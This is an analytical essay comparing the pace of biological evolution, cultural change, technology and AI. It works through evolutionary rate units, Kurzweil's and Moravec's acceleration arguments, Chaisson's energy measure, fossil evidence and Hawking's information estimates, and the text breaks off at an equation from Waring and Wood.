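# How fast technology and AI change compared with biological evolution

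## What is being compared, and how speed is measured

Living things, human cultures and engineered machines all accumulate improvements over time, apparently at very different speeds. Speeds also vary widely within technology. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe how North American blacksmiths took about a century to turn the light European trade axe into the heavier, flat-backed felling axe, while modern engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip every 18 months for almost half a century. Contrasts like this have long led people to conclude that change sped up when knowledge passed from genes into brains, books and machines. Some add that artificial intelligence (AI) is the next and fastest step.

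Whether technology and AI change faster than biological evolution depends a good deal on what is compared and in which unit. Here, a "medium of change" is whatever stores and passes on accumulated improvements: genes, learned culture, or designs and software.

### How each medium accumulates change

In organisms, new variants arise from mutation and from the reshuffling of genes in reproduction, and neither process is directed toward what the organism needs. Selection occurs when carriers of some variants leave more offspring than carriers of others. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, models one such step using human height. In the model, taller people have slightly more children, so the parents of the next generation, weighted by number of children, average 1% taller than their generation as a whole. If half of the variation in height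 is heritable, the children are about 0.5% taller, a little under a centimetre, and the other half of the parents' height difference is not inherited. Better nutrition may explain the actual rise in human height. The next step has to wait for the next generation, and it starts from the genes and bodies then alive, with no plan for later generations.

Generation length therefore limits the pace of evolution. Bacteria, whose generations last minutes, can adapt very quickly. In humans, the strongest signal of selection that Boyd and his co-authors cite is the gene variant that lets northern Europeans digest milk sugar, which took roughly 5,000 years to become moderately common. There are minor exceptions. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) lists epigenetic mechanisms, chemical marks that change how genes act, as a way for organisms to pass on some acquired traits.

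Cultural evolution, the change in knowledge, skills and artefacts that people learn from one another, escapes this limit in two ways. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, points out that people modify techniques on purpose and teach the results, so the variation is biased toward useful changes. People also learn from many others besides their parents. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, use the standard names for the routes of transmission: vertical (from parents), oblique (from unrelated elders such as teachers) and horizontal (among peers). Learning from parents tends to keep a culture stable, whereas a single teacher or celebrity with many followers can change it quickly. When Tamariz, Walker and colleagues surveyed Australian students and their families and friends, they found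 that religiosity and political orientation passed clearly from parent to child, but musical and reading habits did so much less clearly.

It is not settled how much of culture spreads by the slow route, from parents to children. Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza concluded that the Aka, foragers in the Central African Republic, learned over 80% of their cultural traits from their parents, but *Memory, innovation and vertical learning* notes that such estimates are controversial.

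Culture accumulates because learners start where others stopped. A hunter who had to invent a bow from nothing would probably fail, and any improvements he made would be lost when he died. If he copies a good bow instead, he can work on adjusting its width or taper, and his grandchildren begin from the adjusted version. He does not need to understand why the bow works. If he copies the thickness, taper and sinew plaiting of his uncle's better bow, and only the plaiting matters, he still ends up with a better bow.

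None of this guarantees fast change. European shipbuilders took more than 500 years to develop the modern ship's rudder, and many of their changes were in the wrong direction. Perreault gives the example of Japanese smiths, who made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. He says that conformism and the punishment of people who break norms slow change.

Engineering grows out of culture and differs from it in degree. Engineers start with an intended function, test designs against it, and record the best one in a form that others can copy exactly. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* discusses Richard Dawkins's contrast between the foresight of people who make watches and telescopes and the blindness of natural selection. Copying is easiest with software. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, observes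 that for an AI device to reproduce, someone need only transfer its algorithms to another device. *Pan-Evo* adds that a bad change does little harm among very many replicas, since testing soon weeds it out. Physical machines benefit less from easy copying, because someone still has to build each one from the drawings.

### Growth rates, darwins and haldanes

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each period. Its doubling time then stays constant. At 2% a year, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.02, or about 35 years.

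In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If successive doublings take 100, 50 and 25 years and keep halving, infinitely many of them fit into 200 years, so no real quantity can follow the curve for the full 200 years. An S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential at first, but it later slows and levels off at a ceiling.

Biologists have their own unit of speed. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane suggested it in 1949, in a paper that appears again in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). He wanted to compare teeth, shells and bones of different sizes, so he worked with proportional change: a bone that lengthens by 10% in a million years counts the same whether it started at one centimetre or thirty. If a trait has mean size x₁ at one date and x₂ at a later one, and the interval between them is Δt million years, then

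rate in darwins = ln(x₂ / x₁) / Δt.

One darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.72) per million years. Haldane's main example was a cusp on the molars of early horses, which grew from 4.67 to 8.36 millimetres over about 16 million years. The natural logarithm of its size rose by 0.582, and dividing by 16 gives 0.036 darwins, or 36 millidarwins.

The same formula works for anything with a positive size. A trait that grows 2% in one year changes by ln 1.02 = 0.0198. Dividing by the time in millions of years (0.000001) gives about 19,800 darwins. A quantity that doubles every two years changes by ln 2 = 0.693 over 0.000002 million years, or about 347,000 darwins.

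| Quantity | Darwins | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Horse molar cusp (Haldane) | 0.036 | 19 million years |
| One darwin | 1 | 693,000 years |
| Growth of 2% a year | 19,800 | 35 years |
| Doubling every two years | 347,000 | 2 years |
| Transistors per chip (Boyd and colleagues) | 462,000 | 18 months |

Haldane thought that a rate of one darwin would be exceptional in nature, where he had in mind fossils spanning millions of years, and that domesticated animals and plants had changed at thousands of darwins. Measured rates fall as they are measured over longer periods (the rate–interval effect), so a rate measured over one year can't be compared directly with one measured over ten million.

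He also saw a weakness in his own unit. Selection works on the differences within a population, one generation at a time, but the darwin accounts for neither those differences nor the number of generations. Gingerich therefore named a second unit after him. The haldane measures change in standard deviations per generation. It is the difference between the two means of the logged measurements, divided by their pooled standard deviation and then by the number of generations. In the height example, the mean rises by 0.005 on the logarithmic scale and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the change over one generation is 0.1 haldanes. With 25-year generations, the same change equals 200 darwins.

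Measuring in generations instead of years can change the answer considerably. Haldane compared the horse cusp with the height of the human skull relative to its length, starting from the Peking Man fossils. The skull took about 70,000 years to change by one standard deviation and the cusp about 1.5 million, so the skull changed roughly 21 times as fast. Counted in generations, the figures were 3,500 and half a million, which makes the skull more than 140 times as fast. Haldane put no great weight on a comparison of single traits, and his date for the skulls was a 1940s estimate, but the sevenfold difference between the two ratios comes entirely from humans breeding later than early horses did.

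The haldane is hard to use for artefacts. Perreault chose darwins to compare tools with animals because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations, and because nobody knows what counts as a generation for objects such as arrowheads.

### Why equal rates need not mean equal progress

On these figures, an economy that grows 2% a year changes over half a million times faster than the horse's tooth. The arithmetic is right, but the ratio is hard to interpret because quantities can grow at the same rate without sharing a common unit of improvement. The tooth figure describes a length. Economic output is a sum of goods and services weighted by their prices, and it can grow because people make more of the same things. A machine's performance is whatever a chosen test measures, and twice as many transistors need not make a computer twice as useful to its owner. A stock of information can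 double because someone copied every file.

Frozen Evolution, a text on evolutionary biology, warns against comparing a change in length with a change in volume. If an animal keeps its shape while its length grows 2% in a year, its length changes at 19,800 darwins and its volume at 59,400. Because the darwin measures proportional change, it also requires a scale with a true zero. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is not a doubling, since the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68 degrees.

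Darwins measure how fast a trait changes, not whether it improves. Perreault dropped the sign, so a pot wall that becomes thinner and one that becomes thicker by the same factor over the same period have the same rate. The choice of trait also affects the comparison. Haldane remarked that palaeontologists are naturally most interested in the characters that evolve fastest, while others barely change for very long periods. Comparing a famous technology with a typical bone makes the same kind of selection, but only on the technology side. Perreault compared only simple linear dimensions, such as the length of a projectile point and the size of an animal's body part, which removes the mismatch of units but leaves out most of what people mean by technological progress.

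### Four meanings of "qualitatively faster"

When people say that AI, or technology in general, is qualitatively faster than what came before, they can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

Sometimes people mean only that one steady rate is higher than another. If one quantity doubles every 35 years (19,800 darwins) and another doubles every two years (347,000 darwins), both grow exponentially, and those two rates fully describe the difference.

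A stronger claim is that the growth rate itself rises, so that the doubling time shrinks, as in hyperbolic growth. A short record cannot establish this, since one quick doubling after a slow one may be chance. Boyd and his co-authors write that technology has shown an "exponentially increasing rate of change" over most of the last millennium, but this phrase is ambiguous. In ordinary exponential growth, the amount added each year already increases exponentially while the percentage stays fixed. The doubling time gets shorter only if the percentage rises.

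A sudden jump above trend can be mistaken for a lasting acceleration. Suppose a machine's performance doubles every two years, and one new design raises it eightfold, which is six years of progress at once. If the old pace then resumes, the growth rate is the same before and after the jump, but an average over a period that includes the jump will be higher.

Finally, the process that produces improvement may change. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, build a mathematical model of this. Each member of a population picks one of two actions. The first succeeds with probability p and the second succeeds otherwise, and whoever picks wrongly leaves no offspring. The population grows fastest in the long run when a share p of its members picks the first action. If the share is some other number f, the growth lost per generation is

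p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

When p is 0.8 and f is 0.5, the loss is 0.19 on the logarithmic scale, so the population typically falls about 18% further behind a well-matched one each generation.

Lo and Zhao then compare how quickly three processes remove the loss after the environment changes. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, so the population adapts only as members who already behave well multiply. If they are rare at the start, this can take arbitrarily long. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they learned. Under what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, the agent-directed process is fastest in the long run and the Darwinian slowest. Generating more variants always helps, but on hard problems the gain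 approaches a limit.

These theorems describe a very simple population and give no figure for any actual AI system. They also require agents to judge their variants against the right target, a condition that matters in engineering, where results depend on the test. If the target is wrong, more search leads the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving.

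In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use this fourth meaning when they argue that AI systems able to evolve could mark a shift in the units and substrates of evolution. According to the research organisation HUN-REN's account of the paper, such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, whereas organisms must wait for useful mutations. Their argument is about what may soon emerge. A new process may not speed up growth, for instance if experiments in the physical world still take as long as before. Growth can also speed up without a new process when people spend more on the old one.

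The three main views differ in which of these meanings they rely on. The first is that a single accelerating process runs from early life through human culture to machines, with AI as its latest stage. The second is that change speeds up in separate jumps, each occurring when a new medium begins to carry it. The third is that AI is a fast but ordinary technology that will spread and improve under the same kinds of limits as earlier technologies.

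## The view that one accelerating process runs from life to machines

Some writers treat living things and machines as products of one process that has been speeding up for billions of years. They see AI as its next product and expect it to arrive quickly, because each earlier stage took less time than the one before.

### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), gives the best-known version of this view. Kurzweil argues that evolution involves feedback, because the methods that one stage produces become the tools of the next. DNA gave early life a way to record the results of evolutionary experiments, which later organisms built on. Once animals had settled body plans, organs such as the brain could evolve quickly. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) calls this process "indirection". Evolution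 created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use technology to create better technology. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they left many details of the next generation's design to computers.

Kurzweil argues that progress has kept getting faster throughout the history of life and technology because each stage leaves better tools for the next. By his dates, primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, the major novelties of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* a few hundred thousand. Fire, the wheel and other early technologies took tens of thousands of years. By AD 1000 a major change of technique took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. The rate of acceleration in such a list depends on which milestones are included, so the claim that better tools speed up progress needs separate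 evidence.

For computers, Kurzweil turns the mechanism into equations. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount people spend on computing. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing power that people pay for:

V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂NV.

If spending is constant, W and V grow exponentially with a fixed doubling time. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate of W rises with it, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth. His equations give a double exponential, but the formula he prints as their solution describes a slower curve, in which the logarithm of V rises with the square of time. The speeds he plotted for 49 calculating machines seem to fit double exponential growth. Computer speed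 per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2001.

Kurzweil's extra acceleration comes from growth in spending on computers, which he assumes rather than derives, and that spending can't outgrow the economy forever. His equations also have no term for ideas becoming harder to find, or for experiments that take as long as they always did. He grants that any single technique levels off, but expects a new one to take over each time. For cells and animals, he has only an analogy with tools, and no measure comparable to calculations per dollar.

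Kurzweil uses "Singularity" to mean technological change so rapid that it ruptures human history, although he says growth rates stay finite. In his later books *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects it around 2045.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in one century

Kurzweil says the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He estimates that the rate doubles every ten years, so a calendar year would bring two years' worth of progress in 2010, four in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100.

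The total depends on the rate used within each decade. If each decade is counted at its final rate, the century's total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If each is counted at its starting rate, the total is 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 512) = 10,230 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the area under the curve 2^(t/10) from t = 0 to t = 100, which is (10 / ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,760 years.

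| Way of counting | 21st century | Its first 25 years | 20th century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decade at its closing rate | 20,460 | 100 | 20 |
| Smoothly rising rate | 14,760 | 67 | 14 |
| Each decade at its opening rate | 10,230 | 50 | 10 |

Kurzweil's figures match the closing-rate count, which counts each period at the rate reached by its end. He expects a century of progress in 25 calendar years, whereas with a smoothly rising rate it would take about 30. In 2001 he estimated that the whole 20th century amounted to 25 years of progress, and in 2004 he put it at 20. The choice of counting method matters little to his argument, because every method gives the 21st century 1,024 times as much progress as the 20th.

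The assumed doubling time matters far more. If the rate doubled every 20 years, the smooth total would be about 895 years. Nobody has measured this doubling time, because a "year of progress" is not a defined unit. Kurzweil says that evolution increases "order", meaning how well information fits a purpose. By this definition, doubling the size of a data file adds no order, and a short theory can have more order than a long one. The definition is sensible, but it gives no way to compare how much order the eye and the telephone added. Kurzweil instead relies mostly on how fast inventions spread, which took about a century for the printing press and a few years for mobile phones.

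Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years also requires less acceleration than it seems to. Ordinary exponential growth, which adds more each year, would be enough if the total grew by a steady 7.2% a year and so doubled every ten years. Kurzweil believes that the doubling time is shrinking as well, but he did not assume this in calculating the figure.

### Robots and the evolution of brains

In *Robots, After All*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) claims more specifically that robot intelligence is retracing the evolution of animal minds about 10 million times faster. To compare brains with computers, he used the retina, nervous tissue whose work engineers can also do by computer. Its circuits detect edges and movement in a million regions of the image about ten times a second, or 10 million detections a second. A robot-vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching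 the retina takes more than 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).

Scaling up by mass gives about 50,000 MIPS per gram of nervous tissue, or 75 million MIPS for a 1,500-gram human brain, which Moravec rounds to almost 100 million. A guppy's 0.01-gram brain has an estimated capacity near that of a 2003 personal computer. He calls the extrapolation "risky", and his estimate depended on how he scaled. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explains that he first scaled from retina to brain by the number of neurons and got a tenth of the later figure. He switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones.

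Animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains as capable as a guppy's perhaps 200 million years later. Moravec estimates that robots made similar progress in about 20 years, or 10 million times as fast. At the same pace, robots would need about 35 years to match the remaining 350 million years of evolution leading to humans, and would do so around 2038.

Moravec's argument works only if evolutionary time is a fair guide to engineering difficulty, and there are reasons to doubt that. Natural selection was not aiming to produce intelligence, and every intermediate animal had to survive and breed, whereas roboticists have a goal and can study finished brains. Moravec also takes a ratio from one stage of development and applies it to another that may be much harder. Even if the ratio stays constant, it means that robotics advances at a faster steady speed than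 evolution did, without itself accelerating.

His second argument was about hardware. Personal computers in 2003 were about 100,000 times too weak to match a brain, and closing that gap would take 17 doublings. He expected this to take 20 or 30 years. He expected the robots to come in four successive generations and to take somewhat longer.

| Comparable animal | MIPS | Expected by about | New ability |
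|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 10,000 | 2020 | Programmable for almost any simple chore |
| Mouse | 300,000 | 2033 | Learns from reward and failure |
| Monkey | 10 million | 2043 | Rehearses actions in simulation |
| Human | 300 million | 2053 | Abstracts and generalises |

Moravec had revised his predicted dates before. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performed a trillion operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach this in about ten years. By 2004, as Moravec recounts, his estimate for the brain had risen to 100 trillion, and he expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by about 2030. Part of the delay came from how laboratories spent their money. The price of computing fell steadily, but for decades they used the savings to buy more machines instead of faster ones, and robots stayed at about 1 MIPS until around 1990.

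By 2026, hardware was ahead of Moravec's timetable but robots were behind it. Graphics cards costing about a thousand dollars could already do several hundred trillion low-precision operations a second in the early 2020s, although these operations are simpler than the instructions Moravec counted. But no robot in 2020 could do nearly all simple chores, and robots of that kind were still not in common use in 2026. Language models were writing software and mathematical proofs, which is closer to the work of his fourth generation, without first passing through a lizard or mouse stage. If machines gain abilities in a different order from animals, they are not retracing animal evolution, and a single ratio can't measure their progress.

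### Energy flow per kilogram

In *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2015) proposes comparing systems by energy rate density, which is the energy that flows through a system each second divided by the system's mass. Unlike instructions per second, it applies to both a star and a tree. The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so its energy rate density is 0.0002 watts per kilogram. For an adult who weighs 65 kilograms and eats 2,800 kilocalories a day, the figure is about 2 watts per kilogram. Chaisson prefers this to measures of information, which rank organisms oddly. For example, an apple has about 57,000 genes and a human about 22,300.

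| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | about 1 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 20 |
| Modern society | 50 |
| Most powerful jet aircraft | about 3,000 |

When Chaisson plots such values against the dates at which the systems first appeared, the curve rises slowly for stars and galaxies, faster for organisms and fastest for societies and machines. Doubling times for human societies can be calculated from a series in Chaisson's *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014). The doubling time for energy use per kilogram was about 2.7 million years between australopithecines and hunter-gatherers, 220,000 years between hunter-gatherers and early farmers, 6,000 years between farmers and industrialists, and 270 years over the last 200 years. These are rough estimates, and because the periods also get shorter, the rate–interval effect may account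 for part of the speed-up.

The figure for society also depends on what Chaisson counts as its mass. Modern people use an average of 2.6 kilowatts each, which equals 50 watts per kilogram only when divided by the weight of human bodies, about 52 kilograms per person. The calculation leaves out the buildings, roads and vehicles that use much of the energy, and including them would make the figure much lower. But for a laptop, he divides by the weight of the laptop.

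Energy rate density misses most of the improvement in computing. If engineers halve the energy needed for the same calculation, a machine of the same weight scores lower. ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s, used 6.4 watts per kilogram, and a MacBook uses 28, just over four times as much. The Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s used 32. Yet the number of transistors on a leading chip rose roughly 100,000-fold between the first personal computers and the chips that Chaisson calls state of the art. He writes that the rise in energy rate density for computers "generally parallels Moore's law", the regular doubling of transistors per chip, but his figures don't show this.

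Jet aircraft score about 150 times higher than brains on Chaisson's measure. He accepts this result because he proposes a measure of complexity and "not necessarily of intelligence". His position is consistent, but it means his curve can't show that minds or designs are improving faster.

Some binary stars are also a problem for the measure. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) gives them a theoretical maximum equivalent to about 6.5 watts per kilogram, three times the value for a human body. Chaisson answers that systems with such extreme flows are unstable and explosive, not constructively complex. The book replies that the outbursts of these binaries generally leave them undisturbed. If someone has to judge which energy flows are constructive, the measure loses much of the objectivity that made it appealing.

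Chaisson also draws a milder conclusion than Kurzweil. He expects machines to challenge human dominance, but he finds no sign in his data of a uniquely important event, and he counts the origin of life and the Cambrian explosion as singularities of the same kind. He reads no purpose or direction into the rising curve, and in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014) he describes complex systems as evolving "unceasingly, uncaringly, and unpredictably".

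### Whether evolution has a direction

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould denied that anything drives life towards greater complexity. Peter Turney sets out Gould's argument in *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility as a Largest-Scale Trend* before answering it. Natural selection adapts organisms to their local surroundings, so primates may gain from becoming more complex while most parasites do better by becoming simpler. Average complexity can still rise, because nothing much simpler than a bacterium can stay alive. Gould compared evolution to a drunkard who staggers at random beside a wall. On average he ends up further from the wall, even though nothing pulls him away, because he can't walk through it.

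In the simplest walk of this kind, the typical distance from the wall grows with the square root of time, so the drunkard must walk four times as long to get twice as far. Gould's account therefore explains a rising average but not an accelerating one, and if biological evolution did speed up, the acceleration would need another explanation.

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen answers Gould by describing evolution as learning. Selection eliminates variants that fail, which reduces uncertainty about what works and so, in the technical sense, creates information. Heylighen accepts that there are setbacks and that a changed environment can make old adaptations useless, but he holds that evolution is clearly progressive in the long run. This argument does not deal with the parasites, since the tapeworm's ancestors "learned" to do without a gut in exactly this sense.

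Turney (1999), in *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution*, suggests that evolvability, the capacity to evolve, increases over the course of evolution. Suppose that two organisms are equally fit, but the fittest child of the first is likely to be fitter than the fittest child of the second. The first parent is more evolvable. Selection can't favour that parent directly, because both parents are equally fit, but it can favour that parent's descendants.

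Turney tested the idea in a simulation of 2,000 digital organisms. Each had 50 traits, and each trait had a switch that was either open, which let the trait mutate, or closed, which locked it. Fitness depended only on how many traits matched a target, and a tenth of the target changed after every 8,000 births. An open switch did not itself raise its organism's fitness, yet the share of open switches rose from half to about 95% over 5 million births. As the run went on, the population also gained more fitness between target changes, which is what Turney means by faster evolution.

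Turney's second model, from 2000, removes the limit on the number of traits. Organisms start with none and are as likely to lose one by mutation as to gain one, and their mutation rates can also evolve. About a fifth of the target changes after every hundred births. Over 10 million births, both the genomes and the fitness gained between changes kept growing. When he kept the target fixed, mutation rates fell to zero in all ten runs, after 165,300 births on average, and growth stopped. Unlimited growth seemed to require at least 10% of the target to change every hundred births. Local selection can produce a lasting trend even when the environment changes at random, if it changes fast enough.

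Turney claims only that such a trend is possible. The model makes the trend easy to produce, because an extra trait has an even chance of matching the target and maintaining it doesn't reduce fitness, whereas a real parasite must spend energy on every organ it keeps. Fitness is also a count of matching traits, so a longer genome has more matches to lose and regain whenever the target changes. The growth of the genome may therefore explain the rising gains, without any increase in the proportional rate of change.

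### What the fossil record shows

Simulations can't settle whether real evolution sped up, and counting innovations is a poor test. Turney points out that recent times are better recorded than the distant past, and that nobody has an objective threshold for what counts as an innovation. He offers three predictions that don't depend on such a count. If evolution sped up, life should have spread into empty territory at an accelerating rate and recovered from catastrophes more and more quickly, and species should have had ever shorter lifetimes as newer rivals displaced them.

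The fossil evidence suggests that lifetimes have grown longer, contrary to Turney's prediction. *Decline in extinction rates and scale invariance in the fossil record* describes it as widely accepted that the average extinction rate of genera or families fell over the Phanerozoic, roughly the last 541 million years. *Models of Extinction*, a review, finds the same overall decline for families. Lower extinction rates mean longer lifetimes. Kröger, Franeck and Rasmussen (2019), in *The evolutionary dynamics of the early Palaeozoic marine biodiversity accumulation*, found that the life expectancy of genera rose from 5 million years in the late Cambrian to more than 10 million in the Ordovician and Silurian. Turney's prediction was about species, though, and a genus survives as long as any one of its species does. Genera could last longer even if the species within them died out sooner, so these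 findings are evidence against his prediction but do not refute it.

Recovery times after mass extinctions are harder to interpret because they did not shorten steadily. According to *Palaeoecology of the Hiraiso Formation (Miyagi Prefecture, Japan)*, full recovery from the end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, took longer than recovery from any other mass extinction, including the two great extinctions before it, and longer than the scale of the losses would suggest. After the asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago, the number of genera took about 10 million years to recover, which *Ferns as facilitators of community recovery following biotic upheaval* describes as comparable to earlier recoveries or even faster. Mammals regained their former variety and body size in about 100,000 years.

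*The timing and nature of marine ecosystem recovery* reports that marine diversity regained its level from before the end-Permian extinction by the Middle Triassic if one corrects for uneven sampling of fossils, but only in the Middle Jurassic, tens of millions of years later, if one uses the raw counts.

Fossils therefore give little support so far to the idea that life in general has accelerated. Kurzweil's feedback could still operate in technology, but the acceleration would then have begun with human tools rather than continued a biological trend.

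## The view that change speeds up when a new medium carries it

Change could also have sped up in a few separate jumps, with no steady acceleration between them. On this view, change through genes happens at one pace, and change through learned culture is much faster. Some writers expect machines to bring a third pace.

### From artificial organs to libraries

The idea goes back at least to Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician and physical chemist. *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* introduces two papers from 1922 in which he argued that natural selection favours organisms that capture more energy. In 1945 he added that humans now adapt mostly by making artificial aids to their senses and limbs. He called this "exosomatic evolution", meaning evolution outside the body, and thought it far faster than change in anatomy. For example, a telescope lets a person see farther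 without the many generations of selection needed to evolve sharper eyes.

Lotka was writing about tools, but the astronomer Carl Sagan applied a similar argument to information in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977). In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Creatosaurus, he says a human DNA molecule has 5 billion pairs of nucleotides, the chemical letters of the genetic code, and contains 20 billion bits of information. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) He reasons that if humans need more than some tens of billions of bits to survive, something other than genes has to supply them, because genes change too slowly.

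In notes from IIT Kanpur on Sagan's *The Dragons of Eden*, a reader objects that 5 billion letters hold only 10 billion bits. The reader is right, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of four letters. A full set of human DNA actually has about 3 billion pairs, or 6 billion bits. If anything, the correction helps Sagan's argument, since a smaller genetic store would run out sooner. But storage space was probably not the limit, because some lungfish have more than ten times as much DNA as humans. Genes can't take in new information quickly, and that part of Sagan's argument doesn't depend on the number of bits.

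According to Athenarium's *Our bargain with nature*, a summary of the book, Sagan treated the appearance of early reptiles, some 315 million years ago, as "a symbolic turning point" towards life dominated by brains. The blog post *Genes to brains to writing to books to libraries to internet* (2017) reprints a passage from *Cosmos* in which he added a third store of information. He wrote that, perhaps ten thousand years ago, people needed to know more than their brains could conveniently hold, so they began to keep information outside their bodies and eventually built libraries.

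### Hawking's count of bits

In his lecture *Life in the Universe* (Hawking, 1996), the physicist Stephen Hawking tries to estimate how fast the records in DNA and in books change. He says that evolution worked by natural selection on random mutations for about three and a half billion years. For the last ten thousand years or so, he says, humans have been in an "external transmission phase", in which the record in DNA has barely changed while the record in books has grown enormously.

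| Quantity | Hawking's estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| Useful information in human DNA | 100 million |
| One paperback novel | 2 million |
| A national library of 5 million books | 10 trillion |
| Change in useful human DNA per year | about 1 |
| New books in English per year (50,000) | 100 billion |

The figure for DNA is a few million bits of useful change divided by the several million years since human ancestors split from the other apes, or roughly one bit a year. The figure for books is 50,000 times 2 million, or 100 billion bits a year. The raw ratio between the two rates is therefore about 100 billion to one.

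Hawking grants that the great majority of published information is "garbage" but says that useful information still accumulates millions, if not billions, of times faster in books than in DNA. For that to be true, between one in 100,000 and one in 100 published bits must be useful, or the equivalent of half a book to 500 books a year. He gives no evidence for either share.

He also counts only the useful bits in DNA, which cuts its total from about 6 billion to 100 million, but counts every bit in the library. This is how he finds that books hold 100,000 times as much information as DNA. If only one in 100,000 of the library's bits is useful, the library holds 100 million useful bits, the same number as the genome.

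His comparison is also uneven, because the 100 billion bits a year include everything publishers printed, while the one bit a year includes only what remained in human DNA after selection and chance had eliminated nearly everything else. The closest genetic counterpart to a new book is a new mutation. Each newborn carries roughly 70 new mutations, so about 130 million births a year produce about 9 billion. At two bits each, that is about 18 billion bits a year. Most of these mutations have no lasting use, but neither do most books.

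To compare lasting stocks of information, we can average the growth of Hawking's library over his ten thousand years. If we use the shares of useful information he implies, the library gained between 10,000 and 10 million useful bits a year.

| What is compared | DNA, bits per year | Books, bits per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting useful change against everything printed | 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
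| All new mutations against everything printed | 18 billion | 100 billion | about 6 |
| Lasting useful change against lasting useful books | 1 | 10,000 to 10 million | 10,000 to 10 million |

The last row is the fairest comparison, and it still puts books far ahead, although it depends on a guess about how much of a library is useful. Bits are also a poor measure of effect, because a novel of 2 million bits may change nothing, while a change to a single letter of DNA lets many northern Europeans drink milk as adults.

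Hawking also saw a limit to the external phase, because the brains that have to process the information still evolve at the Darwinian pace. Someone who read a book a day would need about 15,000 years to finish a national library, so people specialise in ever narrower fields. He thought that knowledge could not keep growing exponentially for long. He expected the external phase to be short and to give way to a third, "self designed evolution", in which people rewrite their own DNA or build machines that redesign themselves.

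### Major transitions in evolution

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a handful of events in which living things became organised at a new level. These included the origins of chromosomes, complex cells, multicellular bodies and human societies with language. In many of these events, units that had reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The way information was stored and passed on often changed too.

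The evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka worked out this second feature in more detail. Waring and Wood (2021) summarise her list in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*.

| New level of organisation | New means of inheritance |
|---|---|
| First protocells | Copying of genetic material, where earlier units had only broken into fragments |
| Simple cells | Information in the cell fluid, outside the genes |
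| Complex cells | Chromosomes and inherited organelles |
| Multicellular organisms | Eggs and sperm, and more ways to keep cells specialised |
| Cultural groups | Imitation, teaching and the handing on of artefacts |

This framework does not require a new medium to be faster, and earlier changes of medium did not always speed things up. DNA probably replaced RNA in early life because it is more stable, and a stable molecule preserves improvements by changing less. Multicellular bodies made generations longer. A bacterium can divide within an hour, but an elephant takes more than a decade to reach breeding age. If culture changes faster than genes, the reason must lie in how culture works.

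Biologists also disagree about whether humans have been through such a transition. Waring and Wood quote Szathmáry's later judgement that human groups are too transitory for a major transition in the purely biological sense. In *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, an economist asks whether grain farming should count as a major transition of its own rather than as a form of culture.

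### The case that culture is displacing genes

Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, argue that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main human system of inheritance. To explain why culture should be faster, they adapt an equation that breeders use to predict how a herd or crop will respond to selection. It appears in a preprint by Waring and Wood, *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*:

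ΔZ = h²S / G.

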